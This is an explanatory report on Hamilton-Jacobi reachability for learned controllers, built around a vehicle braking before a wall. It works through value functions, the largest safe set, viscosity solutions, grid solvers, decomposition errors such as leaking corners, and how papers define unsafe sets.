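# Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and the safe and unsafe sets of learned controllers

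## Background: dynamics, failure and learned policies

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method from control theory for computing which situations a machine can still recover from and which will inevitably lead to failure. The engineer supplies a model of how the machine moves, the limits of its motors or brakes, and a description of what counts as failure. The method then divides all possible situations into a safe set and an unsafe set. It is named after the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, a partial differential equation from nineteenth-century mechanics, and the solution to a version of that equation encodes the two sets. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, list automatic aircraft landing, aerial refuelling and path planning for many vehicles among its uses. More recently, engineers have applied it to controllers that are neural networks trained on data, whose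 behaviour nobody can predict by reading their parameters.

### A vehicle and a wall

A vehicle moves along a straight track that ends at a wall. Its distance from the wall is p metres, and its velocity is v metres per second, where v is negative when the vehicle moves towards the wall. These two numbers make up its *state*, which *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) defines as a collection of variables that suffices to characterise a system and predict its behaviour. Distance alone is not enough, because a parked vehicle and one approaching at 10 m/s may both be 5 m from the wall but will move very differently over the next second.

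The *control* is whatever the machine can set at each instant. Here it is the acceleration u, which can lie anywhere between -5 and 5 m/s². The dynamics are two short equations:

dp/dt = v,  dv/dt = u.

For an approaching vehicle, a positive u means braking, and 5 m/s² is firm braking for a car. A *trajectory* is the path of the state over time once the starting state and the controls are fixed. A vehicle that starts 20 m from the wall and approaches it at 10 m/s hits it after 2 seconds if it does nothing. If it brakes fully from the start, it stops within those 2 seconds, 10 m from the wall.

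Real vehicles are also subject to a *disturbance* d, an input that nobody chooses, such as wind, a slope, worn brakes or model error. The dynamics are then dx/dt = f(x, u, d), where x is the whole state. The usual treatment assumes only that d stays within known bounds, and plans for the worst value at every moment. Stopping from 10 m/s takes 10 m of track with perfect brakes, 12.5 m if the disturbance can cancel 1 m/s² of braking, and 50 m if it can cancel 4 m/s². Wide bounds therefore rule out much harmless driving, but if the bounds are too narrow, the guarantee does not apply to the actual vehicle. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) focuses on this trade-off. Worst-case planning also allows d to change abruptly from one instant to the next, which is probably too pessimistic for a quantity that is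 unknown but constant, such as the weight of the load.

### Policies learned from data

A *policy* is a rule that assigns a control to every state. "Brake fully when the wall is closer than 12 m, otherwise hold speed" is a policy, and so is a neural network that computes u from p and v.

There are two common ways to train such a network. In *reinforcement learning*, the designer writes a reward that scores each step, for example one point per metre travelled and minus 1,000 for a crash. The network starts out more or less random. A training program runs it many times, usually in simulation, and adjusts its parameters to make actions that led to a high total score more likely. In *imitation learning*, the program collects states and the controls that a human driver or other expert chose in them, then fits the network to reproduce those choices, so the designer doesn't need to write a reward.

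Both procedures, in their ordinary form, improve average performance, so a policy can score well and still fail disastrously on rare occasions. If the trained policy crashes once in 10,000 runs, the reward above falls by an average of only 0.1 points per run, which the policy can offset by driving ten centimetres further. Imitation also suffers from missing data, because a competent driver is almost never 11 m from a wall at 10 m/s. The recordings therefore contain almost nothing about what to do there, although full braking would still prevent a crash.

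Testing does not easily close the gap. A policy that crashes once in 10,000 runs has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 test runs without a scratch. To show with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below one in 10,000, a tester needs roughly 30,000 clean runs, and the result holds only for conditions like those in the test. Hsu and colleagues note that the field of autonomous driving has a name for this difficulty, the "long tail": dangerous events are often improbable because they are extreme, so they slip through a statistical assessment. A vehicle may even fail every single time in some unusual condition and still look safe in the statistics. (They are relaxed about statistical guarantees where little is at stake, as with a robot vacuum cleaner.)

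Moving a policy from simulation to hardware adds a further risk, since small differences between training and use can make a neural network perform badly. Fisac and colleagues describe the precautions taken in earlier demonstrations of learned control. One team had a trained pilot ready to take over the helicopter, another practised power slides on an empty test track, and a third flew its quadrotor inside a net. These precautions were sensible, but they are hard to use on a public road.

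### Failure now and failure later

The *failure set* contains the states that count as failure in themselves. For the vehicle, these are the states with p < 0. It is best to measure p from a line slightly in front of the bricks, so that at p = 0 the vehicle has no room left but has not yet hit them.

A *margin function* ℓ turns this set into a number. It takes a state and returns a value that is negative exactly when the state is in the failure set. The standard choice is the signed distance: outside the failure set, the distance to it; inside, minus the distance to the way out. For the vehicle that gives simply

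ℓ = p.

The permitted region can have almost any shape. Fisac and colleagues require only that it include its own boundary and stay the same over time, and the signed distance can then always serve as ℓ. If the system can fail in several ways, the designer can define a margin for each and set ℓ to the smallest. If a speed limit of 15 m/s is added, for example, ℓ becomes the smaller of p and 15 - |v|, but the designer must then decide how many metres of distance should count the same as one metre per second.

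The margin describes only the present instant. A vehicle 5 m from the wall and approaching at 10 m/s has a margin of 5, the same as a vehicle parked at that spot. If the moving vehicle brakes as hard as it can, at 5 m/s², it is 3.1 m from the wall after 0.2 seconds, still moving at 9 m/s. After 0.4 seconds it is 1.4 m away at 8 m/s, and just before 0.6 seconds it hits the wall at about 7 m/s. Any other choice of control makes it hit sooner and faster. The braking distance from 10 m/s is v²/(2 × 5), or 10 m, so with only 5 m left the vehicle has not yet failed but can no longer avoid the collision.

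Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, works through the same braking problem and gives the established robotics term for such states, *inevitable collision states*. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, give a similar example of a car in a bend. If the steering is wrong for a fraction of a second, the car does not leave the road at once, but it may reach a state from which no steering will keep it on. The failure becomes visible only some time after the action that made it unavoidable. In the braking problem, a monitor that checks only ℓ would treat 5 m as safe and sound the alarm too late to prevent the collision.

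### Sets that a controller can stay inside

A *controlled invariant set* is a set of states that some controller can keep the system inside forever, starting from any state in the set. If there is a disturbance, the controller must be able to do this for every disturbance within the bounds. To be safe, the set must also contain no failure states. Invariance does not guarantee this, since the set of all states, including crashes, is trivially invariant.

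The set of all states with p ≥ 0 fails the test because it includes the vehicle at 5 m and 10 m/s, which cannot avoid the wall. The set of states in which the vehicle stands still in front of the wall passes, because the controller sets u = 0 and the vehicle never moves. This behavior is safe but not useful, and Hsu and colleagues remark that some customers might return a robot that never moves.

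A driver who never brakes harder than 2 m/s² gives an example in between. This driver needs v²/4 metres to stop, so the set contains all states where the vehicle is approaching and p ≥ v²/4, and all states where it is standing or moving away and p ≥ 0. Checking the edge is enough to show that this set is controlled invariant. By a theorem that Mitio Nagumo proved in 1942, a given policy keeps the system inside a set with a smooth boundary exactly when the motion at every boundary point does not lead outwards. On the curved part of the edge, where p = v²/4, braking with u = 2 changes p - v²/4 at the rate v - (v/2) × 2, which is zero, so the state moves along the edge until the vehicle stops with its bumper at the line. On the straight part, p = 0 and the vehicle is standing still or moving away, so u = 0 keeps it in the set.

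So the set is safe, but it is smaller than it has to be. At 10 m/s it requires 25 m of track, which excludes a vehicle with 15 m, even though harder braking would stop that vehicle with 5 m to spare. This matters in practice because a supervisor that confines a learned policy to an overly small safe set will block good driving.

### Which sign means safe

From here on, the margin ℓ is nonnegative where the system has not failed and negative where it has. The value function V is the lowest margin the system will ever reach if the controller acts as well as possible, so it is nonnegative where failure is avoidable and negative where it is not. Derajić and Fisac and colleagues use the same signs.

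Many papers use a different sign convention from this report's, and the differences are easy to miss. Wabersich and colleagues measure signed distance to the *permitted* states, which makes it negative inside that set, and then negate it when they define the value. Bansal and colleagues describe a general "target set" by a function that is zero or negative on it. If the target is a failure, that matches the convention here except on the boundary, which they count as part of the target. If the target is a goal, such as a landing strip, negative values are desirable, and the controller tries to minimize the function instead of maximizing it.

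Other papers use a cost that is positive when the system has failed. Converting between the two conventions requires multiplying the margin and the value by -1 and exchanging every maximum with a minimum. A condition such as "V at most -0.5" becomes "V at least 0.5". Without this conversion, a reader would mistake a vehicle 5 m from the wall for one 5 m inside it.

### Where the method came from

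The mathematics of safe and unsafe sets grew out of work on missiles at the RAND Corporation, which then studied military problems for the US Air Force. Isaacs worked there from 1948 to 1954, according to MacTutor's biography *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, while colleagues were looking for the best way to steer a missile at an aircraft. Isaacs saw that they also had to ask how the aircraft should best evade, and so arrived at *differential games*, in which two players with opposed aims continuously steer one system. The first paper, *Games of Pursuit*, which Breitner dates to November 1951 in *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*, includes a motorist trying to run down a pedestrian in a large empty parking lot. The theory stayed in internal RAND papers until Isaacs's book of 1965. Bernhard (2015) explains in *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games*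 that the main task in such a game is to find the surface, called a barrier, that separates the "capturable" starting states from the "safe" ones. If the pursuer is the disturbance and capture is failure, these are the unsafe and safe sets.

*Viability theory*, which the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin and others developed from the 1970s, arrived at much the same object from a different starting point. It studies systems that have to stay within limits, in biology and economics as well as engineering. Aubin and Cellina's summary in *Differential Inclusions and Viability Theory* starts with Nagumo's theorem and goes on to the regulation of controlled systems. The theory's central concept, the viability kernel, is the set of all states from which at least one possible future stays within the limits.

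Most engineers now use the version that Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin published in 2005 in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*. They proved that the solution of a time-dependent equation describes the set of states from which an adversary can force the system into a target within a given time. A closely related earlier method computed the shortest time to reach the target. That time can jump at the edge of the set, where accuracy matters, and it is constant everywhere outside, so it can't help steer a system that is still safe. The new solution is continuous and informative both inside and outside the set, but the memory and time needed to compute it on a grid grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Mitchell and colleagues could handle up to three variables interactively and four or five slowly. Two decades later, Derajić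 still puts the practical limit of grids at roughly five or six.

Researchers first applied reachability to learning controllers by letting a partly trained policy act freely inside the computed safe set and switching to a computed safe control near the set's edge. Fisac and colleagues tried this on a small quadrotor that was using reinforcement learning to follow a vertical path close to the ground. Although the safety analysis treated it as a simple point mass, the quadrotor learned to fly without ever crashing. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes such work as "traditional", because a solver computes the value function from a model, and gives most of its space to methods that learn the value function instead.

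## The largest safe set and how it is computed

To find the value V of a state x, consider every control signal from that state, meaning every way of choosing u from now on. Each signal produces one trajectory, and each trajectory has a moment at which the margin ℓ is lowest. V is the best of these lowest margins:

V(x) = sup over u(·) of [ inf over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(ξ(t)) ],

where ξ(t) is the state after t seconds. ("Sup" and "inf" are the maximum and the minimum, with allowance for extremes that trajectories approach but never reach.)

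For the vehicle in front of the wall, V takes two lines of thought. If the vehicle is standing still or moving away, the controller can prevent it from ever coming closer, so the present margin is the lowest. If it is approaching, full braking loses the least track, namely v²/10 metres. Hence

V = p for v ≥ 0,  V = p - v²/10 for v < 0.

At 10 m/s, V is therefore 5 at a distance of 15 m and -5 at a distance of 5 m. V is never larger than ℓ, because the minimum over time includes the present. In this example, the difference between ℓ and V is the braking distance.

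### The disturbance as an opponent

If there is a disturbance, V becomes the outcome of a game. One player chooses u to maximize the lowest margin, and the other chooses d, within its bounds, to minimize it. The result can depend on who moves last. Suppose a loose cable can reverse a vehicle's steering at any instant. The vehicle always turns the wrong way if d is chosen after u, and the right way if u is chosen after d.

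The standard rule lets the disturbance respond to the present control but not to future ones. Formally, the opponent picks a *non-anticipative strategy* β, which turns control signals into disturbance signals and can't treat two control signals differently until they differ. The value is then

V(x) = inf over β of sup over u(·) of [ inf over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(ξ(t)) ].

Bansal and colleagues explain that one of the possible winds will happen to be the worst for the chosen control, so this advantage doesn't mean the wind is reacting to the pilot. The assumption is cautious, because a guarantee that holds against a well-informed opponent also holds against a less informed one. Often it doesn't change the result. If the disturbance just adds to the acceleration, so that dv/dt = u + d, the worst d pushes an approaching vehicle towards the wall whatever u is, and the order of moves doesn't matter. A disturbance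 of up to 1 m/s² then changes the value of an approaching vehicle to p - v²/8.

### Why the states with V ≥ 0 form the largest safe set

Let S be the set of states with V ≥ 0. Then S is controlled invariant, contains no failure states, and contains every other set with these two properties. The proof is easiest if we assume that there is no disturbance and that a best control signal exists.

S contains no failure states, because V ≤ ℓ. If V is at least 0, so is ℓ.

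A controller can keep the system in S forever. From any state in S, the best control signal keeps the margin from dropping below 0. At any later time, the rest of that signal keeps the margin nonnegative from the state the system has reached. That state's value is therefore at least 0, so it is also in S.

S contains every safe set. If M is a controlled invariant set without failure states, then from any state in M, some controller keeps the system in M forever, so the margin is never negative on the resulting trajectory. V at that state is the best lowest margin that any controller can achieve along a trajectory, so it is at least 0, and the state belongs to S.

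The gentle driver's set, which requires p ≥ v²/4 for an approaching vehicle, is one such M. It lies inside S, which requires only p ≥ v²/10. Fisac and colleagues state the corresponding result for the game: the states with V ≥ 0 form the largest set in which a controller can keep the system despite any disturbance within the bounds.

The assumption that a best signal exists matters only at V = 0. For example, a thruster that can only push fully left or fully right can hold a position more closely by switching faster, but never exactly. If any deviation counts as failure, the value at that position is 0, although no signal achieves it. For the vehicle, braking fully and then standing still is a best signal, so the assumption holds.

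### An equation for the value function

No computer can go through all control signals, because there are infinitely many. *Dynamic programming* avoids this by looking only a short time δ ahead and using the value of the next state for everything after that. To set it up, let V(x, t) be the best lowest margin between time t and a fixed end time T. Then, approximately,

V(x, t) = max over u, min over d, of min{ ℓ(x), V(x + δ f(x, u, d), t + δ) }.

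At the end time there is no future left, so V(x, T) = ℓ(x). As δ shrinks to zero, the relation becomes the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality*:

min{ ℓ(x) - V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + H(x, ∇V) } = 0,

with H(x, ∇V) = max over u, min over d, of ∇V · f(x, u, d).

The gradient ∇V gives how fast V changes with each state variable, and f gives how fast each state variable changes with time. Their dot product is the rate at which V changes because the state is moving. The *Hamiltonian*, H, is that rate when both players choose optimally, and adding ∂V/∂t accounts for the shrinking horizon.

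Neither quantity inside the braces can be negative. The difference ℓ - V is nonnegative because the value never exceeds the present margin. The sum ∂V/∂t + H is nonnegative because V is a minimum over the remaining time. As time passes, that minimum covers fewer moments, so V can stay constant or rise along a best trajectory but cannot fall.

At least one of the two quantities must also be exactly zero. If the system has yet to reach its lowest margin, V stays constant until it does, so ∂V/∂t + H = 0. If the current margin is the lowest, V = ℓ, and V can rise afterwards.

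When the horizon is long enough, V usually stops depending on t. The time derivative disappears, which leaves min{ ℓ - V, H } = 0. The vehicle's formula can be checked by hand. Here H is the largest value of

(∂V/∂p) v + (∂V/∂v) u

for u between -5 and 5. If v < 0, then ∂V/∂p = 1 and ∂V/∂v = -v/5, which is positive. The best choice is u = 5, so H = v - v = 0, while ℓ - V = v²/10 is positive. The smaller of the two is zero, as required. If v ≥ 0, then ∂V/∂v = 0 and H = v, which is not negative, and ℓ - V = 0. The equation holds again.

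The same calculation gives the safest control, which is the u that attains the maximum in H. For an approaching vehicle the coefficient of u is positive, so the safest control is full braking, even at walking pace and 100 m from the wall. Because H is linear in u, only the sign of the coefficient matters, and the rule almost always picks one of the extremes. When the vehicle is moving away, the coefficient is zero and all controls tie, in which case Fisac and colleagues allow any choice. Once V is available, a controller needs only its gradient at the current state, so most of the computation is done beforehand.

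### What a short horizon misses

With h seconds left, a vehicle approaching faster than 5h m/s cannot stop before time runs out. Its best lowest margin is the distance left after h seconds of full braking:

V = p + vh + 2.5h².

This also satisfies the variational inequality. The gradient is (1, h), so H = v + 5h. Since h falls by one second for every second that passes, ∂V/∂t = -(v + 5h), and the sum is zero. For a vehicle approaching at 10 m/s, the values are:

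| Horizon | Value at v = -10 | Smallest distance classed as safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | p | 0 m |
| 0.5 s | p - 4.375 | 4.375 m |
| 1 s | p - 7.5 | 7.5 m |
| 1.5 s | p - 9.375 | 9.375 m |
| 2 s or more | p - 10 | 10 m |

A horizon of 1 s therefore overstates safety. At 8 m the value is 0.5, which looks safe because the vehicle avoids the wall for one second. By then it is 0.5 m from the wall, still moving at 5 m/s, and needs 2.5 m to stop. Derajić notes that the states that pass a finite-horizon test generally don't form a controlled invariant set.

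The horizon has to cover the slowest escape, which takes |v|/5 seconds for this vehicle, so it must be at least two seconds at 10 m/s and six at 30 m/s. In practice, engineers bound the speeds they consider and extend the horizon until V stops changing.

### Kinks and viscosity solutions

With one wall, V has a gradient everywhere. This is unusual. Put a second wall at p = 40, so that ℓ is the smaller of p and 40 - p. For a vehicle moving towards the first wall,

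V = min{ p - v²/10, 40 - p }.

At 10 m/s the two expressions are equal at p = 25. V rises by one metre per metre of distance just below 25 m and falls at the same rate just above 25 m. At 25 m, V has a kink and no gradient, so the equation has no ordinary meaning there. Kinks also occur where two escapes are equally good, such as passing a tree on the left or on the right.

If the equation has to hold only where V has a gradient, and not at the kinks, it has too many solutions. A simpler equation shows the problem. Suppose W must be zero at both ends of a 40 m track and satisfy 1 - |dW/dp| = 0 wherever it has a gradient in between. The distance to the nearer end is one solution, and its graph is a tent with its peak in the middle. Any zigzag with slopes of 1 and -1 that starts and ends at zero is also a solution.

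A *viscosity solution* must also pass a test at its kinks. If a smooth function ψ touches V at one point and lies above it nearby, the left-hand side of the equation must be at least 0 when the derivatives of ψ replace those of V. If ψ touches V from below, the left-hand side must be at most 0. The tent passes because smooth curves can touch its peak only from above, with slopes between -1 and 1, so 1 - |dψ/dp| is at least 0. Every zigzag with a valley fails because a flat curve can touch the valley from below, which makes the left-hand side 1 - 0 = 1 when it must be at most 0.

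The true value function passes the test because it satisfies the dynamic programming relation. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (2018) proves this by contradiction for a version of the problem in which later margins count less. Suppose ψ touches the value function from above at some state, and the margin there is lower than ψ by ε. The dynamic programming relation would then make the value at that state at least ε/2 lower than itself, which is impossible. A similar argument covers the Hamiltonian term.

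For a finite horizon, the viscosity solution is also unique, since the condition V(x, T) = ℓ(x) determines it. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) proves this for avoiding failure and for several related tasks, such as reaching a goal on time. The proof requires only that the functions describing the sets be continuous. The sets may move, so the result also covers moving obstacles.

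With an infinite horizon, the equation can have more than one solution. In the single-wall example, let W be the smaller of V and -5. Wherever V is above -5, W is constant, so its gradient and Hamiltonian are zero, while ℓ - W is positive. Elsewhere W equals V. W therefore solves min{ ℓ - W, H } = 0 and is also a viscosity solution, yet it classes a vehicle parked 50 m from the wall as unsafe. Solvers avoid this by starting from ℓ and extending the horizon step by step, which leads to the largest solution, the true V. Another remedy is to discount later margins, which makes the solution unique. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proves uniqueness for discounted goal-reaching problems with both finite and infinite horizons.

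### Solving the equation on a grid

The standard algorithm covers the state space with a grid and stores a value at each point, starting with ℓ, the value at the end time. It then works backwards in small time steps, each of which Derajić describes as two operations. The first estimates the gradient from neighbouring grid points, finds the best u and the worst d at every point, and adds Δt × H to the stored value. The second caps the result at ℓ. The program stops when further steps change the values by less than some tolerance.

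For the vehicle, a suitable grid might have 101 values of p from -10 to 40 m and 101 values of v from -20 to 20 m/s, with time steps of 0.01 s. At the start V = p, which doesn't depend on v, so braking adds nothing to H in the first step. At points with v = -10, H is therefore -10, and the first step gives V = p - 0.1. Faster approaches now have lower values than slower ones. The gradient in v is 0.01, so braking adds 5 × 0.01 to H, which becomes -9.95, and the second step gives V = p - 0.1995. After 100 steps, or 1 s, V is about p - 7.525, close to the exact value of p - 7.5.

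The cap matters for vehicles moving away from the wall. At v = 10, the first operation gives p + 0.1, and the cap restores p. Without it, the program would compute the margin at the end of the horizon instead of the lowest margin on the way. With a horizon of 1 s, a vehicle 5 m inside the wall and moving out at 10 m/s would then have a value of 7.5, since it could be 7.5 m clear of the wall by the end. A *backward reachable set* contains the states that end up in the failure set at exactly the final time. A *backward reachable tube*, which is usually the right object for safety, contains the states that enter the failure set at any time up to then.

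The time step must be short enough that the state doesn't skip over grid cells. Solvers also add a little artificial smoothing. This keeps the calculation stable and steers it towards the viscosity solution, but blurs V at its kinks. Such details can noticeably change the result. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) compared a new solver with an established program on a pursuit game with four state variables. The new solver's unsafe set was 7.1 to 7.5% smaller, because the two programs used different smoothing and treated the edge of the grid differently. When those settings matched, the sizes agreed to within 0.6%. A state near the computed boundary is therefore best treated as undecided.

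The main limitation is the number of grid points. A grid with 101 points per dimension has about 10⁴ points for two state variables, 10⁶ for three, 10⁸ for four and 10¹² for six. At four bytes per point, a single copy of V in six dimensions would occupy over four terabytes. Halving the grid spacing in six dimensions multiplies the number of points by about 64 and also requires shorter time steps. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* reports that grid methods have seen practical use on systems with at most six dimensions. A rigid body has six variables for position and orientation alone, so a model that includes its velocities has more than six dimensions.

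Faster hardware has changed what can be computed below that limit. Weekly and Bayen wrote a solver for graphics processors and timed it on a workstation card and on a Jetson AGX Thor, a computer small enough to mount on a robot. The three-variable problem is Air3D, a standard benchmark in which one aircraft tries to avoid another.

| Problem | Points per dimension | Workstation | Onboard computer |
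|---|---|---|---|
| Air3D, 3 variables | 51 | 8.9 ms | 29 ms |
| Air3D, 3 variables | 101 | 102 ms | 355 ms |
| Pursuit game, 4 variables | 31 | 16 ms | 54 ms |
| Pursuit game, 4 variables | 51 | 222 ms | not reported |

Previously, engineers usually computed V once, which took minutes or hours, and the robot looked up values in a table. If the wind grew stronger than the model allowed, the table no longer applied. A robot with three or four state variables can now recompute the whole safe set many times a second with updated bounds, at least on a coarse grid. Weekly and Bayen have yet to test how much this improves a safety filter. In their closed-loop demonstration, six simulated quadcopters were sent to wildfires in shifting wind.

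The exponential growth remains, and by their own account they "only move the constants". A six-variable problem with 31 points per dimension has 961 times as many points as the four-variable one. Even at the same speed per point, the workstation would take about 16 seconds to solve it.

### Splitting a system into smaller ones

Sometimes a large problem consists of smaller ones that barely interact. Suppose the vehicle can move over a flat yard instead of along a track. Its state has four variables: the distances p₁ and p₂ from two perpendicular lines and the corresponding velocities v₁ and v₂. A grid with 101 points per dimension has about 10⁸ points. But p₂ and v₂ don't affect how p₁ and v₁ evolve, so a solver can treat each pair separately, on its own grid of about 10⁴ points.

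Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016), in *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, call a part of a system a *self-contained subsystem* if its motion depends only on its own state variables and the control. Subsystems may share state variables. In the *Dubins car*, a simple model of a car that drives at constant speed and can only steer, one subsystem has the east-west position and the heading, and the other has the north-south position and the heading.

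Whether the parts can be recombined without error depends on the shape of the failure set. Suppose the obstacle is a shed that fills the quarter of the yard where p₁ and p₂ are both negative. The vehicle is outside the shed at a given time if either coordinate is nonnegative, so a controller can concentrate on whichever is easier. Chen and colleagues prove that in this case a state is unsafe for that time exactly when it is unsafe in both subsystems. They tested this on the Dubins car with a square obstacle and 251 grid points per dimension. The full computation took about 80 minutes and the split one about 30 seconds, and the sets were indistinguishable.

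This result applies to failure at one time. Over a period of time, a vehicle may be unable to keep p₁ nonnegative throughout, and unable to keep p₂ nonnegative throughout, yet never have both negative at once. It might start alongside the shed with p₁ = -1, leave sideways at 10 m/s, and only later cross the line p₂ = 0. Combining the two tubes would class this safe state as unsafe. Chen and colleagues therefore combine the subsystems separately for each instant and then merge the results over time. They prove that this gives the correct tube if no instant's set is empty. If one is empty, the merged set can leave out unsafe states, which is more dangerous than including safe ones.

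A second kind of error arises when the vehicle has to avoid two things at once. Suppose the shed is replaced by two walls that meet in a corner, so that failure means p₁ < 0 *or* p₂ < 0. The natural way to combine the subsystems is to take the smaller of their values, V₁ and V₂. Suppose also that the vehicle is 12 m from both walls and approaches each at 10 m/s, and that its tyres can provide at most 5 m/s² of total acceleration in any direction. Each value is computed as if the full 5 m/s² were available for its own wall. The vehicle would then need 10 m to stop, so both values are 2 and it appears safe.

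In reality the tyres have to brake in both directions at once. The best the controller can do is brake along the diagonal, which provides 3.5 m/s² against each wall. Stopping then takes 14.1 m, and the vehicle hits both walls. The true value is about -2.1.

Researchers call such a state a *leaking corner*. *Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations*, by He, Mariappan and colleagues, defines it as any state where the combined value differs from the true one. In avoidance problems like this one, the combined value can only be too high, because each subsystem uses the control that suits it best while the real vehicle must choose one control for both. Leaking corners can therefore produce false-safe states, which are classed as safe although failure is unavoidable. If separate motors drove the two directions, each with its own limit of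 5 m/s², the conflict would disappear and the smaller value would be exact. A disturbance shared between the subsystems can lower the combined value instead, because each subsystem assumes its own worst case. Chen and colleagues show that where the method is otherwise exact, the result is conservative.

He and colleagues locate leaking corners by comparing V₁ with V₂. If V₁ is far lower, the controller can act only on the first subsystem while the second still has margin, so the combined value is correct. Errors occur where the two values are close, as in the yard, where both are 2. Their algorithm recomputes the values of those states on the full grid, then checks the neighbours of every state whose value has changed, and continues outwards until no more values change.

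In a test with two state variables, the combined value was wrong at 1,344 of 10,201 grid points after ten time steps. Comparing V₁ and V₂ flagged 1,001 points, and the outward search found the rest, so no errors remained after the repair. With the repair, the computation took 0.17 seconds, compared with 0.34 seconds for solving the full problem.

Weekly and Bayen also tried a quadrotor restricted to a vertical plane, which has six state variables, using 21 grid points per dimension. After a single step of 0.02 s, the combined value was wrong at 3.9 million points, about one in 22. Computing the repaired solution for a horizon of 0.1 s took 263 s, mostly for the repair, which ran without parallel processing. At that rate, a horizon of 2 s, the time the vehicle needs to stop from 10 m/s, would take nearly an hour and a half. Above four dimensions, they still recommend decomposition or a neural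 approximation of V over their own solver.

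## When a state is absolutely unsafe

A vehicle 12 m from a wall and approaching it at 10 m/s has not failed, and full braking would normally stop it within 10 m. It will still crash if its driver never brakes harder than 2 m/s², or if a downhill slope or a tailwind counteracts too much of the braking. Whether this state counts as unsafe therefore depends on the driver and the disturbances. Researchers use at least four sets of bad states, and the vehicle at 12 m belongs to two of them.

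### Four sets

The sets differ in their quantifiers, ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is"). Suppose a disturbance d can add up to 1 m/s² to the acceleration in either direction. As before, ξ(t) is the state after t seconds, and β is a non-anticipative strategy for the disturbance.

| Set | Condition for a state x to belong to it | Distances at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Failure set | ℓ(x) < 0 | below 0 m |
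| Absolutely unsafe set | ∀u ∀d ∃t: ℓ(ξ(t)) < 0 | below 8.33 m |
| States that the worst disturbance can force into failure | ∃β ∀u ∃t: ℓ(ξ(t)) < 0, where d = β[u] | below 12.5 m |
| States lost under one policy π | ∃d ∃t: ℓ(ξ(t)) < 0, where u = π(ξ) | below 50 m for the gentle driver |

Each set contains the ones above it. The gentle driver needs 25 m to stop in calm conditions. The worst disturbance cancels half of the braking, which doubles the distance to 50 m.

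The set for a single policy is the easiest to compute, because there is no best control to search for. For robots that follow a fixed motion policy, *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) proves that the states with nonnegative value form the largest collision-free set that the policy never leaves, and concludes that no correct certificate could be less conservative. That conclusion holds only for the given policy. For example, the gentle driver's safe set excludes a vehicle at 15 m, even though full braking would stop it against the worst disturbance.

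### Between 8.33 and 12.5 metres

If the driver brakes fully and the disturbance d is constant, the stopping distance is v²/(2(5 + d)), where a positive d adds to the braking. At 10 m/s, the stopping distance is 12.5 m for d = -1, 10 m for d = 0 and 8.33 m for d = 1.

From 12.5 m or more, the vehicle can stop under any disturbance. Between 10 and 12.5 m, it can stop if there is no disturbance, but a steep enough downhill slope will make it crash. At 11 m, for example, it needs 4.55 m/s² of deceleration, so it crashes if the slope reduces its braking by more than 0.45 m/s². Between 8.33 and 10 m, the brakes alone are too weak. At 9 m, the vehicle needs 5.56 m/s² and can stop only if something else, such as an uphill slope, supplies the missing 0.56 m/s². Below 8.33 m, it can't stop even with the most helpful disturbance, and only these states are absolutely unsafe.

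A solver can find the absolutely unsafe set with the same equation as before by taking the maximum over d in the Hamiltonian instead of the minimum, which assumes the disturbance helps the controller. For an approaching vehicle, the resulting value is p - v²/12. At 9 m this is 0.67, while the worst-case value is -3.5, so whether the vehicle stays safe depends on the disturbance.

The set to use depends on the decision. A supervisor that has to prevent crashes should keep the vehicle out of every state from which the worst disturbance can cause a failure. A system that prepares for a crash instead of trying to avoid it, for instance by firing an airbag before impact, should act only once the state is absolutely unsafe.

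The two decisions also call for opposite kinds of approximation. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (Wetzlinger and Althoff, 2023) recommends an outer approximation for avoiding obstacles, which contains every unsafe state and perhaps some safe ones. Giving up calls for an inner approximation, because an outer one could lead the controller to give up when the vehicle can still stop.

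### What papers mean by "unsafe"

Most papers call the complement of the largest safe set the unsafe set, or the backward reachable tube. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a robot in this set as "doomed" to fail despite its best efforts, and *CrossSafe* (2026) describes failure from there as inevitable under any policy. Neither definition includes a disturbance, so the unsafe set and the absolutely unsafe set are the same, and the strong wording is justified.

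*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) defines the unsafe set against the worst disturbance, but also describes it as the states where failure is inevitable. That description is too strong when there is a disturbance. It implies that failure is inevitable for a vehicle at 12 m, although the vehicle needs only 4.17 m/s² of braking and will stop in time unless the disturbance is close to its worst.

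*CrossSafe* calls this set the "largest set of unsafe states", while Qadri and colleagues call it the "minimal unsafe set". Both descriptions fit, because the set contains every state from which no controller can avoid failure, and it is also the smallest set that a controller has to stay out of to avoid failure forever.

### The order of the quantifiers

Changing the order of the quantifiers in a definition can change the set it describes. Suppose a boat drifts at 1 m/s towards a thin post straight ahead. It can move sideways at up to 1 m/s, and a current can push it sideways at up to 1 m/s. If an opponent has to choose the whole current in advance, the boat can pass the post, because for any current, some sideways motion will carry the boat to one side. If the opponent can adjust the current in response to the boat, the current can cancel every sideways movement, and the boat hits the post.

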